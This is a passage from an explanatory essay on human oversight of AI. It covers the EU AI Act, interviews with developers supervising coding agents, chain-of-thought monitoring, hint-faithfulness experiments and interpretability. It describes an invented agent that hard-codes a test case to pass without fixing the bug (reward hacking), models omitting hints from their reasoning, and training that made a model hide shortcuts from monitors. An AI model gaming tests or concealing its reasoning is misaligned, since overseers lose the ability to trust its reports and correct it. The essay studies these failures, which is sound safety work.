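Some of the EDPS's examples support Green's second point. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as a tool for recommending cancer treatments, but some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. The EDPS writes that IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough.

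The EDPS also describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that a recruiter in the invented recruitment case might see the list of 11 applicants and still leave them out if the company dislikes career breaks.

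Under the AI Act, human oversight depends on more than explanations such as heatmaps or lists of factors. The Act also requires suitable interface tools, a way to stop the system, and competent staff with authority and support. Oversight is itself one safeguard among several, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

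The Act is a weaker answer to Green, who objects that nobody has shown that the arrangement works. It does require systems that people can oversee "effectively", which a strict regulator could read as a demand for evidence. But providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, and the public does not have to approve the result. Green's proposal was meant for government, and a public vote on every company's hiring software would be impractical. But its first stage, requiring evidence before use, would be reasonable for private employers too.

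The EDPS stops short of Green's remedy and recommends measures such as regular outside audits, a second reviewer, and training on the system's past failures. It also describes a technique from airport security that could supply some of the missing evidence. Software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, records whether the screener notices it, and immediately alerts the screener. An employer could do the same with invented applications. If it planted 40 clearly wrong rejections and the recruiter overturned six, the correct rejection rate would be 15%, and the employer would know that the oversight was not working.

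Such a test is more informative than counting how often people agree with a machine. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted it blindly, but if the system was right 95% of the time, officers who caught every error would have agreed with it just as often. Planted errors would distinguish the two, at least for the kinds of mistake the employer or police force thought to plant.

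## AI agents that report their own reasoning

A coding agent is a language model that plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and checks the result with little help. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Developers who use them closely resemble the overseer that the AI Act describes, because they know the subject, can reject anything the agent produces, and can stop it at any time.

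Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise such agents. Twelve of them used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- A priori control: before assigning a task, they set limits and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
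- Co-planning: they draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves.
- Real-time monitoring: they watch the agent's actions and reasoning, and interrupt if necessary.
- Post hoc review: they check the finished code by reading it, testing it or asking another model to judge it.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored it in real time. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Stepping in did not always work. One developer found that an agent stayed off track even after being corrected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

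Some of the developers' difficulties came from missing information. One developer didn't know what reasoning the agents used, and others didn't know what happened to the data they sent. One worked with an agent that another team had set up and didn't know which model it ran on. One developer estimated that agents' explanations of their own actions were wrong 10% of the time: "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

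The developers also had more code than they could comfortably read. It was harder to follow than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

They coped with four rules of thumb:

- If the plan looks good, the agent's work probably matches it.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
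- A quick look at the code, the agent's reasons or its summary will reveal any problem.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

Not everyone relied on these rules all the time. One developer approved serious software line by line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But the interviews cannot measure how many errors the rules let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants also gave their agents small tasks, and a glance at the plan is a much weaker check on an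 agent that works for hours.

### One bug fix and what the developer can inspect

Suppose an online shop has a 10% discount code that should apply only to goods, but the shop mistakenly applies it to the €5 delivery charge too. With the code, an order for €50 of goods should cost €50 including delivery, but the shop charges €49.50. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The only test checks that this order costs €50.

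The agent adds a line that sets the total to €50 whenever the goods cost €50. The test passes, but a customer who orders €80 of goods still pays €76.50 instead of the correct €77. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on its work without doing the task.

The three accounts of transparency suggest a way to sort what the developer could inspect. The case is invented, and Dhanorkar and colleagues did not use the sorting below.

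| Account | What the developer could inspect | Would it reveal the shortcut? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-centred | The plan ("correct the discount, run the test") and the agent's progress | No, because both steps appear complete |
| Model-centred | The agent's written reasoning | Only if the agent wrote about the shortcut |
| Model-centred | The activity inside the network | Perhaps, to a specialist with access to it |
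| Ecology-centred | The changed code | Yes, if the developer reads that line |
| Ecology-centred | The test | No, but a test with other orders would |
| Ecology-centred | The agent's permissions | No, but they limit what else it can damage |

The last group fits its account loosely, because permissions and tests constrain any solution, whoever writes it, while the changed code is the agent's output. But all three concern the software and remain useful even if the agent describes its work falsely.

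A better test would state the rule that every order must obey:

total = 0.9 × goods + delivery

If the developer ran this on 1,000 randomly chosen orders, nearly all would fail. Like a mass balance in a process plant, the rule exposes faults that nobody listed in advance. It also makes the second rule of thumb workable. One participant argued that developers could stop reading code if the tests fully captured what the designers wanted. That condition is hard to meet because someone has to know the rule and write it down. If the agent also writes the tests, they may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

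### Text written before the answer

The written reasoning in the table is called a chain of thought. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes its input through many layers of calculation, then adds the new token to the input for the next pass. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, which Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares to showing one's working.

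A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation. For the €80 order, a model might write that 80 × 0.9 is 72, and then that 72 + 5 is 77. The model can use the written 72 in the second step, so if someone replaced it with 70, the model might well answer 75.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. A chain of thought may not be faithful, because a model can do a simple sum within its layers without relying on written steps, so any steps it writes may not have produced the answer. Training also tends to reward correct answers, and a model can give a correct answer while its chain of thought leaves out much of what influenced it.

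Even an imperfect record can be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's chain of thought on coding tasks. This could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored, o3-mini. In the discount example, a monitor might find a sentence about making the test pass for the €50 order and alert the developer, who would then know which line to read.

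This arrangement fits the interview findings, since the developers were not reading the reasoning themselves. It also makes the person depend on a second machine to decide what deserves attention. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but cautioned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could easily make it unworkable.

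### Planting a hint

Researchers have no full account of a model's computation to compare with its chain of thought, but they can plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. For example, they can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a user believes the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint changed the answer, and a chain of thought that never mentions the hint has omitted part of the reason for that answer.

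Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a large test of this kind on 11 models. The questions were multiple choice, with four options, and every hint pointed to a wrong one. In the main experiment, some hints were tags that marked an answer as verified, and others appealed to the opinion of a user who is usually correct. The models worked under one of three instructions:

| Instruction | Trials | Mentioned the hint |
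| --- | --- | --- |
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% |

The notice about monitoring made no significant difference. Under the first instruction, the rate for individual models ranged from 2% to 57%, though the highest figure came from a model with very few trials.

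Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. Under the first instruction, they answered yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports because, as Mehta acknowledges, the question itself suggests that there was a hint, and a model can reread the earlier text before it answers.

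The low rate of mentions also doesn't measure how often hints influenced answers without being disclosed. The most common outcome was that a model ignored a bad hint and answered correctly, which gave it little reason to mention the hint. Across all three instructions, models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 trials and failed to mention the hint in 382 of them, some of which may have been ordinary mistakes. In another 1,075 trials, models chose one of the other two wrong options. If ordinary mistakes are spread evenly across all three wrong options, models would have chosen the hinted one by chance about 540 times, which is more than the 382. To separate chance from influence, the study would have needed to include trials with the same models and questions but no hints.

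Ordering models to disclose hints led to false reports and less accurate answers. In a separate experiment, Mehta gave the order with questions that contained no hint, and models still reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials. In another experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7% when models had to report hints, and the share that followed the bad hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that writing about a hint makes it more prominent.

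Both results may partly reflect flaws in the method. Software searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" to decide whether a model had mentioned a hint, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A model that obeyed the order and wrote that it saw no hints would apparently have counted as reporting one. This could have inflated both the false reports and the perfect score in the table. The accuracy figures don't depend on the word search, but the questions differed between conditions, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder questions.

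False reports are a problem for a supervisor even if their actual rate is well below 68%. Suppose that one task in 20 contains a misleading influence, and the agent reports all of these but also falsely reports one in a fifth of the other tasks. Of 1,000 tasks, 50 would produce true reports and 190 would produce false ones. A developer who found that about four in five reports were false would soon stop reading them.

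In an experiment with seven kinds of hint, models chose the hinted answer most often when the hint was a user's opinion (45.5%), but mentioned that hint in only 43.6% of trials. Developers routinely give agents this kind of hint when they say what they think is wrong with the code. If an agent then confirms the developer's theory, its reasoning may present something it took from the prompt as independent evidence.

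### When training penalises the reasoning

When a monitor can find shortcuts in a model's chain of thought, developers may be tempted to train the model not to write about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

During the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, measured by its use of terms related to reward hacking. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

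To see how these figures relate, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts increased by 26%, as those features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The total number of shortcuts would rise by a quarter, and the number that the model didn't mention would quadruple. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would see a fall of about 10%, and someone who watched only the vocabulary would think that the problem had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would go from catching 89% of all shortcuts to catching 64%.

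Google compared the penalised run with a similar one in which it had hidden the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the first. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs. The change was in the direction Baker and colleagues had feared in 2025 when they wrote about promoting obfuscation.

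Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because training can accidentally put pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of mistake. It adds that selecting against observed reward hacking may favour kinds that people don't notice.

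The developer with the discount bug therefore cannot tell from a clean chain of thought whether the agent took no shortcut or its training discouraged it from mentioning one. Only the company that trained the model can know whether training penalized such mentions.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that threaten chain-of-thought monitoring. One is solving a problem without writing anything down, which leaves no chain of thought to monitor. The other is controlling what the reasoning text contains, which could let a model make that text look harmless.

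The ability to reason without writing improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n]

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this reasoning. This is a problem for oversight because lower perplexity is a main aim of the initial training, so better models need to write out less of their reasoning.

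draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and wants all leading AI companies to publish theirs, as OpenAI has done. The post also points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model. Such a model sends its input through the same layers several times, so it can do more calculation before it writes each token.

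*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that outside safety researchers thought Astra was reasoning less in visible text than before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Models' control over their written reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that control can increase through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and through training on text from other models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning when it was released, but nobody knew because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

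OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies because a model that could reason silently may still write its reasoning down. It still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

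Training might slow this decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. If the only two possible outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the chain of thought then lets the reader predict the output with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading it reduced the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits.

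The reward doesn't depend on a monitor, so the model gains nothing by learning to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested this reward on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught them to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

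This is encouraging, but text can predict an output without explaining it. In the discount example, a chain of thought that mentioned a special line for €50 orders would be informative and useful to the developer. In a hint experiment, a chain of thought that gave the answer B would predict the output perfectly but leave out the hint that led to it.

### Looking inside the network

A model's internal activity also provides evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Each artificial neuron produces a number for every token the network processes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They can then look for a concept, such as a special case that exists only to pass a test, even when the chain of thought does not mention it.

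One simple tool is a probe, which combines many of these numbers into a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activity values. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high on examples that contain the concept and low on others. A probe can only find what its makers thought to look for, and they need labelled examples to build it. It may also respond to something that accompanied the concept in those examples, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

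Studying the neurons themselves could help to find things nobody had thought of. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November 2026, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This weakens the usual objection that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so its activity has no clear meaning. If a neuron's role is usually clear in context, an auditor can trace an output back through parts with recognisable meanings.

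For now, reading an agent's internal activity serves specialist auditors better than developers with a bug to fix. An auditor needs access to the network, which companies that sell coding agents generally don't give customers. The auditor also needs the skill to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, and time, because a single answer involves an enormous number of activity values. Developers who don't read an agent's reasoning in plain English are unlikely to examine its internal activity. Like the start-up agent in the nuclear simulator, a coding agent works on many components in turn, so one reading of its activity would describe only one moment of a long job.

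An auditor can instead study a model over many tasks before anyone relies on it, as the doctors and researchers did with the pneumonia graphs. If the auditor found that the model tends to write special cases for tests, its maker could change the training, and its users could write tests with more than one order. The maker would have to use the finding carefully, though. Redwood Research warns that training against interpretability tools makes them less reliable, just as it does with chains of thought.

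An auditor's findings might eventually reach the developer as an alert beside a changed file. The developer would then have to open the file and decide whether the line about €50 orders belongs there, which requires knowing how the shop charges for delivery.
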